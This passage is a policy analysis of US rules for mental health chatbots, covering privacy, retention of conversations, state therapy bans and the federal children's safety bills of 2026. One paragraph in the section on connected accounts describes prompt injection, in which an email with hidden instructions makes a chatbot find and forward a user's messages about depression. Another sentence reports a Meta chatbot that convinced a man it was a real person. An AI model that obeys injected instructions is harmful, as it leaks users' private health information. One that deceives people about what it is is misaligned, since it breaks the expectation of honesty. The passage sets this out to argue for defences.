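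Some states go further than the FTC. Washington requires consent before a company collects or shares health data beyond what it needs to provide the service, and separate signed permission before it sells the data. The law applies according to the kind of data involved, so it can cover general-purpose chatbots. California extends its medical confidentiality law to digital services marketed as helping with mental health, which could include Wysa but probably not ChatGPT.

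A court can also demand the message. If the woman's former husband sought custody of their children, his lawyer could ask for her conversations with the chatbot. Federal courts have recognised a privilege for conversations with licensed psychotherapists since 1996, but chatbots have no established equivalent. Altman acknowledged in July 2025 that OpenAI could be required to hand over users' conversations in a lawsuit.

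A lawsuit can affect the privacy of chatbot users who aren't party to it. In May 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. That obligation ended in September 2025, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

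Healthcare Dive quotes the AMA's warning that "a single weakness in a data center" can expose chatbot data. One of the largest known exposures came instead from a "share" button. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, including medical and psychological questions. Users had pressed the button to get a link for someone else, and xAI had let search engines find the linked pages. OpenAI had just withdrawn a similar feature. Amazon also let search engines index shared conversations, according to King and colleagues, although it removed the user's name. Encryption would not have prevented these exposures, but a rule keeping shared pages out of search results by default would have.

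The woman might not be entitled to a warning after a leak. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers certain health records outside HIPAA, if the product that holds them can draw information from more than one source. It would probably apply to ChatGPT Health, but perhaps not to an ordinary conversation. The FTC counts both theft and unauthorised sharing as breaches, and in 2023 it used the rule against GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had shared users' data with advertisers. In a case like Grok's, the company could argue that the user had authorised the disclosure by pressing the button.

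### Utah's HB 452

Utah has enacted some of the limits the AMA wants. HB 452, in force since May 2025, bars the supplier of a mental health chatbot from selling or sharing a Utah user's messages or identifiable health information. It allows exceptions, such as when a healthcare provider requests the information with the user's consent. The supplier can also share information with a contractor that helps run the chatbot, but both must follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if HIPAA covered them.

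Besides requiring labels on advertisements, the law bars a supplier from using what the user writes to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when promoting the chatbot itself. The chatbot may still recommend that the user see a licensed professional. This is a better model than discouraging advertisements because it stops companies from profiting from a user's distress while leaving them some way to fund a free service.

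The main weakness of Utah's law is its definition of a mental health chatbot. The definition covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe they can. Ash could meet this definition, but OpenAI would argue that ChatGPT does not. If ChatGPT did, using a conversation to select advertisements would be illegal in Utah. The AMA's broader test of reasonable use would cover ChatGPT more clearly.

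Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. For a large company, the total would be small if each incident counts as one violation, but serious if each affected user does. The state would also have to discover the violation, which is hard when the company matches advertisements internally.

### Consent, deletion and safety records

The AMA's request for clear consent is reasonable, but consent is a weak safeguard on its own. People rarely read privacy policies, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to study a permission screen. Companies should ask separately about using conversations for training and about human review, and leave both off until the user agrees. Banning advertising based on distress, as Utah does, is safer than asking for permission.

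Limits on how long companies keep conversations are harder to design. Quick deletion reduces what a thief or a hostile lawyer can obtain, but it also destroys evidence. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after he died. If he had deleted them and OpenAI had kept no copy, his parents might never have learned what the chatbot wrote. Investigators would also need the conversations to assess adverse event reports. A company facing lawsuits would have a reason to prefer quick deletion.

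Keeping every conversation is broader than necessary. Congress could require companies to delete most conversations soon after the user asks, and to keep a sealed copy only when their systems flag a serious risk of suicide or violence. Staff could not use the copy for training or advertising, and could open it only for a safety investigation or a court order. Companies could have to delete the copy after a fixed period, perhaps two years, which is California's usual time limit for filing a wrongful death claim.

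In the earlier example of a suicide-risk detector, the company would seal the conversations of about 11,400 people per million in a week at the middle threshold, most of them false alarms. The high threshold would reduce that to about 2,200, but the company would lose the records of more people at risk. The high threshold seems the better choice for storage, since a leaked record would expose someone's worst moments. For everyone else, the company could keep a basic log of the model version, the risk score and whether a helpline appeared, without any text. That would be enough to notice a sudden change after an update, but not to show what went wrong in one conversation.

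A notice should tell users about this exception, including how long the copy is kept and who can open it, because a person who fears that writing about suicide creates a permanent record may write nothing. Existing laws would also need adjusting, since Washington State gives people a strong right to delete their health data.

### Connections to other accounts

The AMA's proposed approval rule would apply to chatbots that act in a user's other accounts. For example, it would stop a chatbot with permission to read a calendar from also sending invitations, which could reveal a therapy appointment to the user's colleagues.

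It would not prevent an attack through an account the user has already connected. A stranger could send the user an email with hidden instructions telling the chatbot to find messages about depression and forward them. When the chatbot reads the inbox, it may follow the instructions as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and developers have reduced it but not eliminated it. Asking for approval when the account is connected does not stop the attack, because the user has agreed to let the chatbot read and send email.

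A stronger rule would require the chatbot to ask again before it sends health information outside the conversation, and to show the user what it will send and to whom. People would soon click through frequent requests, so companies should reserve them for sensitive disclosures. Companies could also keep mental health conversations out of the memory that the chatbot uses for other tasks. This would protect someone who shares a tablet with her family, who might otherwise see the chatbot ask how she is coping with her depression.

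## What Congress and the states have done

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a law on mental health chatbots. The House had passed a package of online safety measures for children, and two Senate committees had approved chatbot bills, but most of the provisions would protect only minors. Seven states had banned AI therapy, and the ban in Illinois is stricter than the one the AMA appears to want.

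### From the GUARD Act to the August votes

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April, eight days after the AMA sent its letters. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsors the bill. It would ban minors from using companion chatbots and ban all chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors or encouraging them to kill themselves, according to the Miami Herald. Companies would have to verify their users' ages. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, voted for the bill although he had introduced a milder one days earlier.

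On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the package exceeded by 11 votes. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes it as a compromise between Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. The committee had approved an earlier version along party lines.

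The chatbot rules in that earlier version came from another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act. Companies would have to tell minors that a chatbot is an AI system and advise them to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Chatbots could not pose as doctors or therapists. Both bills also include referral to crisis services, according to the Congressional Research Service.

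The Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills by voice vote on 5 August, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Two of the bills regulate chatbots directly.

Cruz's own bill, S. 4407, is one of two called the CHATBOT Act. It would require companies to offer family accounts that let parents oversee a child's use, and to get a parent's consent before a teenager opens an account. Teenagers' accounts would start with the most protective settings. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. If a minor were suicidal, the company would have to refer them to a crisis service and notify the parents on any linked family account. According to Sen. John Curtis's office, the committee added several provisions from the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader bill by Curtis and Adam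 Schiff.

The other chatbot bill was Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long chatbots can retain what minors write. As introduced, it would also have stopped companies from using minors' personal data to profile them or train models. The committee's remaining two bills were the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which mainly concerns social media, games and messaging, and a bill for a study of AI toys.

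KOSA is the main obstacle to an agreement with the House. The Senate version would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, and companies that did not could be held liable. The House left out this duty of care. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal had urged House members to vote against it.

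The criticism has some merit, because a company can show a notice and a helpline number without changing how its chatbot behaves. But bills in both chambers, the KIDS Act and S. 4407, would require companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI and to refer those in crisis to help. Congress could pass those rules if leaders were willing to separate them from the fight over social media.

### What has happened since August

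Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the House and Senate planned to negotiate a compromise in the autumn. There is no public sign that they had reached one by early December. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had reported that KOSA seemed unlikely to pass before the November elections but might advance in the "lame duck" session between the elections and the start of the new Congress.

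The Senate has passed other bills in those weeks, including one on weather forecasting on 10 November and one on boxing on 19 November, both unanimously. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* page lists ten announcements between 23 September and 19 November, none about the chatbot bills. On 18 November the committee's Democrats boycotted a session at which it approved twelve bills, which is unlikely to have helped the chances of a bipartisan deal. Staff may still be negotiating in private.

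Any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, even if one chamber has passed it. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and needs new votes in both chambers. KOSA has already lapsed once. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* recounts that the Senate approved it 91–3 in 2024 as part of a larger package, but it then died in the House.

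Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will choose the committee chairs. That alone won't settle the dispute, because the senior Democrats on the two committees disagree about the KIDS Act. Pallone negotiated it, and Cantwell opposed it.

### How the bills compare with the AMA's requests

H.R. 7985, a House CHATBOT Act unrelated to Cruz's bill, would stop companies in fields such as finance, law and health care from letting a chatbot imply that it holds a professional licence, or that a licensed person wrote or checked its replies. The separate CHAT Act, H.R. 7218 in the House and S. 2714 in the Senate, covers companion chatbots.

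The table shows whom each bill would protect under five of the AMA's main requests. A dash means the bill is not known to contain a rule on that request.

| AMA request | GUARD | CHAT | SAFE BOTs | KIDS | CHATBOT (H.R. 7985) | CHATBOT (S. 4407) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | All users | All users | Minors | Minors | – | Minors |
| Prevent users from mistaking it for a licensed professional | All users, through a notice | – | Minors | Minors, in the committee version | All users | – |
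| Require FDA review before diagnosis or treatment | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Refer users at risk of suicide to help | – | Users of companion chatbots | Minors | Minors | – | Minors |
| Require adverse event reports | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The two requests with empty rows would change the most for developers. One reason the rows are empty may be that the Senate's chatbot bills went through the Judiciary and Commerce committees, not the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which oversees the FDA. A bill about children's accounts is also much easier to write than one that defines when a conversation becomes medical treatment.

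Markey's bill comes closest to the AMA's one firm request on advertising, a ban where minors are involved. None of these bills contains a measure to discourage advertising to adults in distress, which the AMA also requested.

Only H.R. 7985 is written for users of every age. The GUARD and CHAT Acts would require disclosure to adults too, but their strictest provisions concern minors. The KIDS Act's chatbot rules would give no new protection to a depressed 40-year-old who confides in ChatGPT every night. Usage estimates support the AMA's request for rules that cover everyone. KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI for mental health in a year, which would be about 43 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. The comparable estimate for people aged 12 to 21 is 8.2 million, some of whom are also adults.

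Members of Congress have understandable reasons to start with children. The best-known deaths were of teenagers, and both parties are more willing to restrict what companies offer children than what adults may choose to use. But some of the people in the psychiatric case reports were adults, and so was Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after a Meta chatbot convinced him it was a real person.

H.R. 7218 would cover only software whose "primary purpose" is to imitate a friend, a companion or a therapist, or to engage the user emotionally in some other way. That definition covers Replika but probably not ChatGPT or Gemini, which have many purposes. Unlike the Senate version, the House version also exempts customer service chatbots, characters in video games and stand-alone voice devices.

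The version of the GUARD Act that the Judiciary Committee approved defines an AI companion much more broadly, as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A chatbot can meet this definition by engaging in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures. A general-purpose chatbot does this whenever a user tells it about a breakup and it responds with sympathy. Read that way, the bill could ban 17-year-olds from ChatGPT unless OpenAI trained it to turn such conversations away. This might prevent some dependency, but it would also cut off the users who found the advice helpful. Congress would do better to specify which features make a chatbot a companion, such as a persistent character that professes affection, than to leave a court to decide how much sympathy qualifies.

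### Rules for minors and the problem of checking age

Besides the advertising ban, the AMA asked for closer scrutiny of chatbots that affect children and adolescents, including age-appropriate testing. The bills mostly rely on other methods. GUARD would keep minors out of companion chatbots, while S. 4407 would put parents in charge. Sen. Brian Schatz, the lead Democratic sponsor of S. 4407, also objected to companies' use of rewards, notifications and targeted advertising to keep adolescents engaged, according to his office's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*. A newer bill by Sens. Andy Kim and Jon Husted combines parental safeguards with a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

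Parental control and testing address different problems. A parent can decide whether a 14-year-old may use a chatbot, but cannot tell whether it will miss a warning sign late in a long conversation. When Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers, chatbots missed signs of illness that the testers had spread across a conversation. Similar tests before release would find such failures, which a consent form would not reveal.

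Rules that protect only minors require a company to know which of its users are minors. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. A company can instead predict age from how someone writes and when they are active, as OpenAI does, or estimate it from a photograph of their face. The strictest option is to check an identity document. Methods that are harder to fool generally require users to give up more information.

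The case for strict age checks is that everything else in these bills depends on them. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would achieve little if a 13-year-old could get past it by entering a false birth year, and a parent can't oversee an account that the company believes belongs to an adult.

A company could limit the burden on adults by asking for documents only when its software flags a user as a likely minor. But the software would miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 of a million users are minors, and that the software flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and miss 10,000. It would also flag 45,000 adults, who would make up a third of the people asked for documents.

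Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that age checks put the privacy of adults and children at risk and threaten access to lawful material, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. The KOSA part of the KIDS Act states that it does not require age verification. Writing on Techdirt, a technology news site, shortly before the House vote, Joe Mullin argued that companies will verify everyone's age anyway, because the package has different age rules for different services and checking everyone is the safest way to avoid liability.

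Mullin's prediction is plausible for large companies, which have the most to lose in court. Privacy also matters more here than on most websites. Leaking an identity document linked to a conversation about suicide would do far more damage than leaking either one alone, and someone who has to show a passport before using a chatbot may decide not to confide in it.

Cruz pointed out that the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography. The ruling only partly helps supporters of the GUARD Act, because the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping sexually explicit material from children, who have no right to it. Minors do have some right to read and discuss other subjects, including their own unhappiness, so a court might scrutinize a law that stopped them more closely. The committee split 15–13 on age verification even for pornography. Liu (2026),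 in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that the bill did not advance because too few senators were present in person.

Requiring parental consent also has drawbacks. Most of the young people in the *JAMA Pediatrics* survey who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody. Some of them presumably would not ask a parent for permission, and a teenager who is afraid of his parents could be worse off if the chatbot notified them. S. 4407 limits the notice to parents already connected to the account, which is better than searching for them, but it appears to have no exception for a child who reports abuse at home.

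The AMA's broader approach would avoid part of this problem. A company doesn't need to know users' ages to tell all of them that the chatbot is AI, refer every suicidal user to help and prevent the chatbot from claiming a licence. These rules would place little burden on adults. Congress could then reserve age checks for the few rules that differ by age, such as those on sexual role-play, where the legal precedent is also strongest.

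### State bans on AI therapy

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Congressional Research Service counts more than ten states with laws on chatbots, and most of those laws take effect in 2027 or later. California's SB 243 and Utah's HB 452 regulate crisis referrals and privacy without banning AI therapy.

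Nevada and Illinois passed the earliest bans, in June and August 2025. They show how much the word "ban" can cover:

| | Illinois (HB 1806) | Nevada (AB 406) |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2025 | July 2025 |
| What companies may not do | Offer or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Present an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care, or offer one specifically programmed to do so |
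| What licensed professionals may do with AI | Administrative work, and tasks such as keeping records, if they remain responsible for the result | Administrative work, if they review the result |
| Exemptions | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy | Self-help material that does not claim to be professional care, and administrative tools for clinicians |
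| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation |
| Who enforces it | The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses therapists | The Division of Public and Behavioral Health |

The Illinois law also limits how therapists may use AI with their patients. A therapist can have software transcribe a session if the patient consents in writing. The software may not hold therapeutic conversations with the patient, detect the patient's emotions or make treatment decisions, and the therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. In Nevada, a therapist who uses AI for more than administrative work can face professional discipline, and public schools may not use AI to do a counsellor's or psychologist's mental health work.

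Whether either law applies depends heavily on how a company designs and presents its product. Nevada's law covers a chatbot only if it is "specifically programmed" to provide care or its maker presents it as a source of care. OpenAI does neither with ChatGPT. Illinois defines therapy more broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but it exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. A company could argue that a general-purpose chatbot falls under that exemption.

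In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people who downloaded Ash in Illinois saw a message asking them to write to their legislators. The message complained that the state had banned apps like Ash but left unregulated the chatbots it had meant to control. Another app, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and started calling it a "chatbot for self care". The new label may have reduced the company's legal risk, but it did not by itself make users safer.

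The argument is sound, though Slingshot, Ash's maker, has an interest in making it. A distressed person in Illinois who can't use Ash can still open ChatGPT. A state could extend its ban to any chatbot that gives therapy, whatever its label, but it would then struggle, like the FDA, to decide when ordinary conversation becomes treatment.

The Illinois ban also differs from the AMA's proposal in making no exception for products that the FDA has reviewed. Even if the FDA authorised Therabot after trials, offering it as a substitute for a therapist would still be illegal in Illinois, unless a court held that federal device law overrode the ban. The trial evidence for adults with mild or moderate depression suggests that the ban is too strict. A state could fix this with one sentence exempting chatbots that the FDA has authorised for treatment, within the limits of the authorisation.

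Enforcement is uncertain in both states. A regulator can easily find an app that advertises therapy but cannot see private conversations. A $10,000 fine is a serious threat to a small start-up but would be negligible for OpenAI unless the state counted each user as a separate violation.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can write a federal rule as a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which pre-empts (overrides) stricter state rules. For example, if a federal law required a chatbot to suggest a break every three hours and a state required one every hour, the state rule would stay in force only if the federal rule were a floor. Congress can also pre-empt state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, and state officials worry most about this.

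In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' federal broadband money at risk. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The order also called for a federal framework that would pre-empt state AI laws, but exempted child safety from that request.

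ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning six months earlier. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes them as filling a gap that Congress had left.

Then in June the White House offered to support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people, if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Free speech groups objected. Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, had tied her bill to pre-emption in a larger package.

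A House draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

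The House removed pre-emption of state AI laws from the KIDS Act, and supporters describe the resulting bill as a floor, meaning that states can set stricter rules. But a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. A floor could still have that effect, because it protects state laws only if courts agree that they are stronger and don't conflict with the federal rule. Companies could litigate that question for every state law that takes a different approach. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would clearly be stricter, but a state that replaced a timed reminder with a permanent notice might have to argue that its rule was stronger.

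The therapy bans are more vulnerable to being overridden by federal law than the laws on children. An exemption for child safety, like the one in the executive order, might not save the Illinois law, which also protects adults. The House draft might have spared it, since Illinois regulates who may offer therapy in the state rather than how companies develop models, but a law that overrode all state rules on AI might not. States have licensed health professionals for more than a century, and Congress would be wise to state explicitly that they keep this power.

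The best argument for a single federal standard is cost. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, and a small developer cannot follow dozens of different laws as easily as Google can. But large differences between states are workable for some products, as Slingshot showed when it treated Illinois differently. The stronger objection to pre-empting state laws is that Congress has passed nothing to replace them. If it pre-empted them before agreeing on its own rules for adults, people who use chatbots for mental health support would lose protection, and Congress would lose information such as the crisis referral figures that companies must begin reporting in California in 2027.

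### Where other groups stand

The American Psychological Association's position is close to the AMA's. In a November 2025 health advisory, it warned people not to rely on chatbots in place of a qualified professional. It called for laws to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, for stronger privacy protection, and for regulators to close gaps in their oversight of digital tools. The American Psychiatric Association shares the AMA's preference for "augmented intelligence". Its 2024 position statement supports AI that assists clinicians without replacing them.

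Like the AMA, these associations represent people whose work a chatbot could replace. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported that state's ban. Their members' stake in the outcome is a reason to check the associations' claims against the trials. The trials support their doubts about using chatbots for severe illness more than any suggestion that chatbots cannot help at all.

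The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, wants lighter rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, which lawmakers have copied from social media bills. Ambrose also warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without doing much for children.

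Ambrose and the AMA could agree on disclosure and perhaps on crisis referral, but they would disagree about what counts as a documented harm. Waiting for reliable rates of suicide or psychosis among chatbot users could take Congress years, because developers hold most of the data. Requiring developers to report that data would suit both positions, since nobody can target safeguards at harms that only developers can count.

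Technology companies rarely oppose chatbot safety outright, because they have more to gain from influencing the details. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. In the federal bills, a phrase such as "primary purpose" in a definition can exclude the most widely used chatbots from a law that still looks strict. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has concentrated on KOSA, which it says would give federal officials too much control over what children read.

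Google's expertise is useful to legislators, who may not know what a detection system can do. But Google also sells Gemini and has been a defendant in lawsuits over Character.AI, so legislators should ask which of its products each proposed exemption would cover. They could also test a draft by checking whether it would cover a few real conversations, including one in which a teenager confides in a general-purpose chatbot.

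Bereaved parents have probably had more influence than any professional group. McQue interviewed Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate in 2025. When parents rallied at the Capitol on 12 May 2026, Cruz promised them that his committee would advance KOSA and other bills, according to The Washington Times (2026). In August, he thanked the parents in the room before the vote. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), from Sen. Blackburn's office, KOSA's sponsors called the committee's passage of the bill a victory for families.

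Parents can show lawmakers what happens when a chatbot fails, and they have made the subject hard for either party to ignore. Their stories are mostly about children, which may help explain why the bills also focus mostly on children.

No bill or sponsor appears to have credited the AMA's letters. The GUARD, CHAT, SAFE BOTs and KIDS bills were already before Congress when Whyte wrote. Cruz and Schatz introduced S. 4407 six days later, so the letters had little time to influence its drafting. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Counseling Association and the American Federation of Teachers among the supporters, but not the AMA. The Congressional Research Service cites the AMA's announcement once, in a footnote, as an example of outside interest in chatbots.

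The AMA's best opportunity may come in 2027, when sponsors have to reintroduce their bills and can change the text. Extending the disclosure and crisis referral rules to adults would need only small changes to bills that already have support in both parties. FDA review and adverse event reports would need a new bill and a sponsor on a committee that oversees the FDA.
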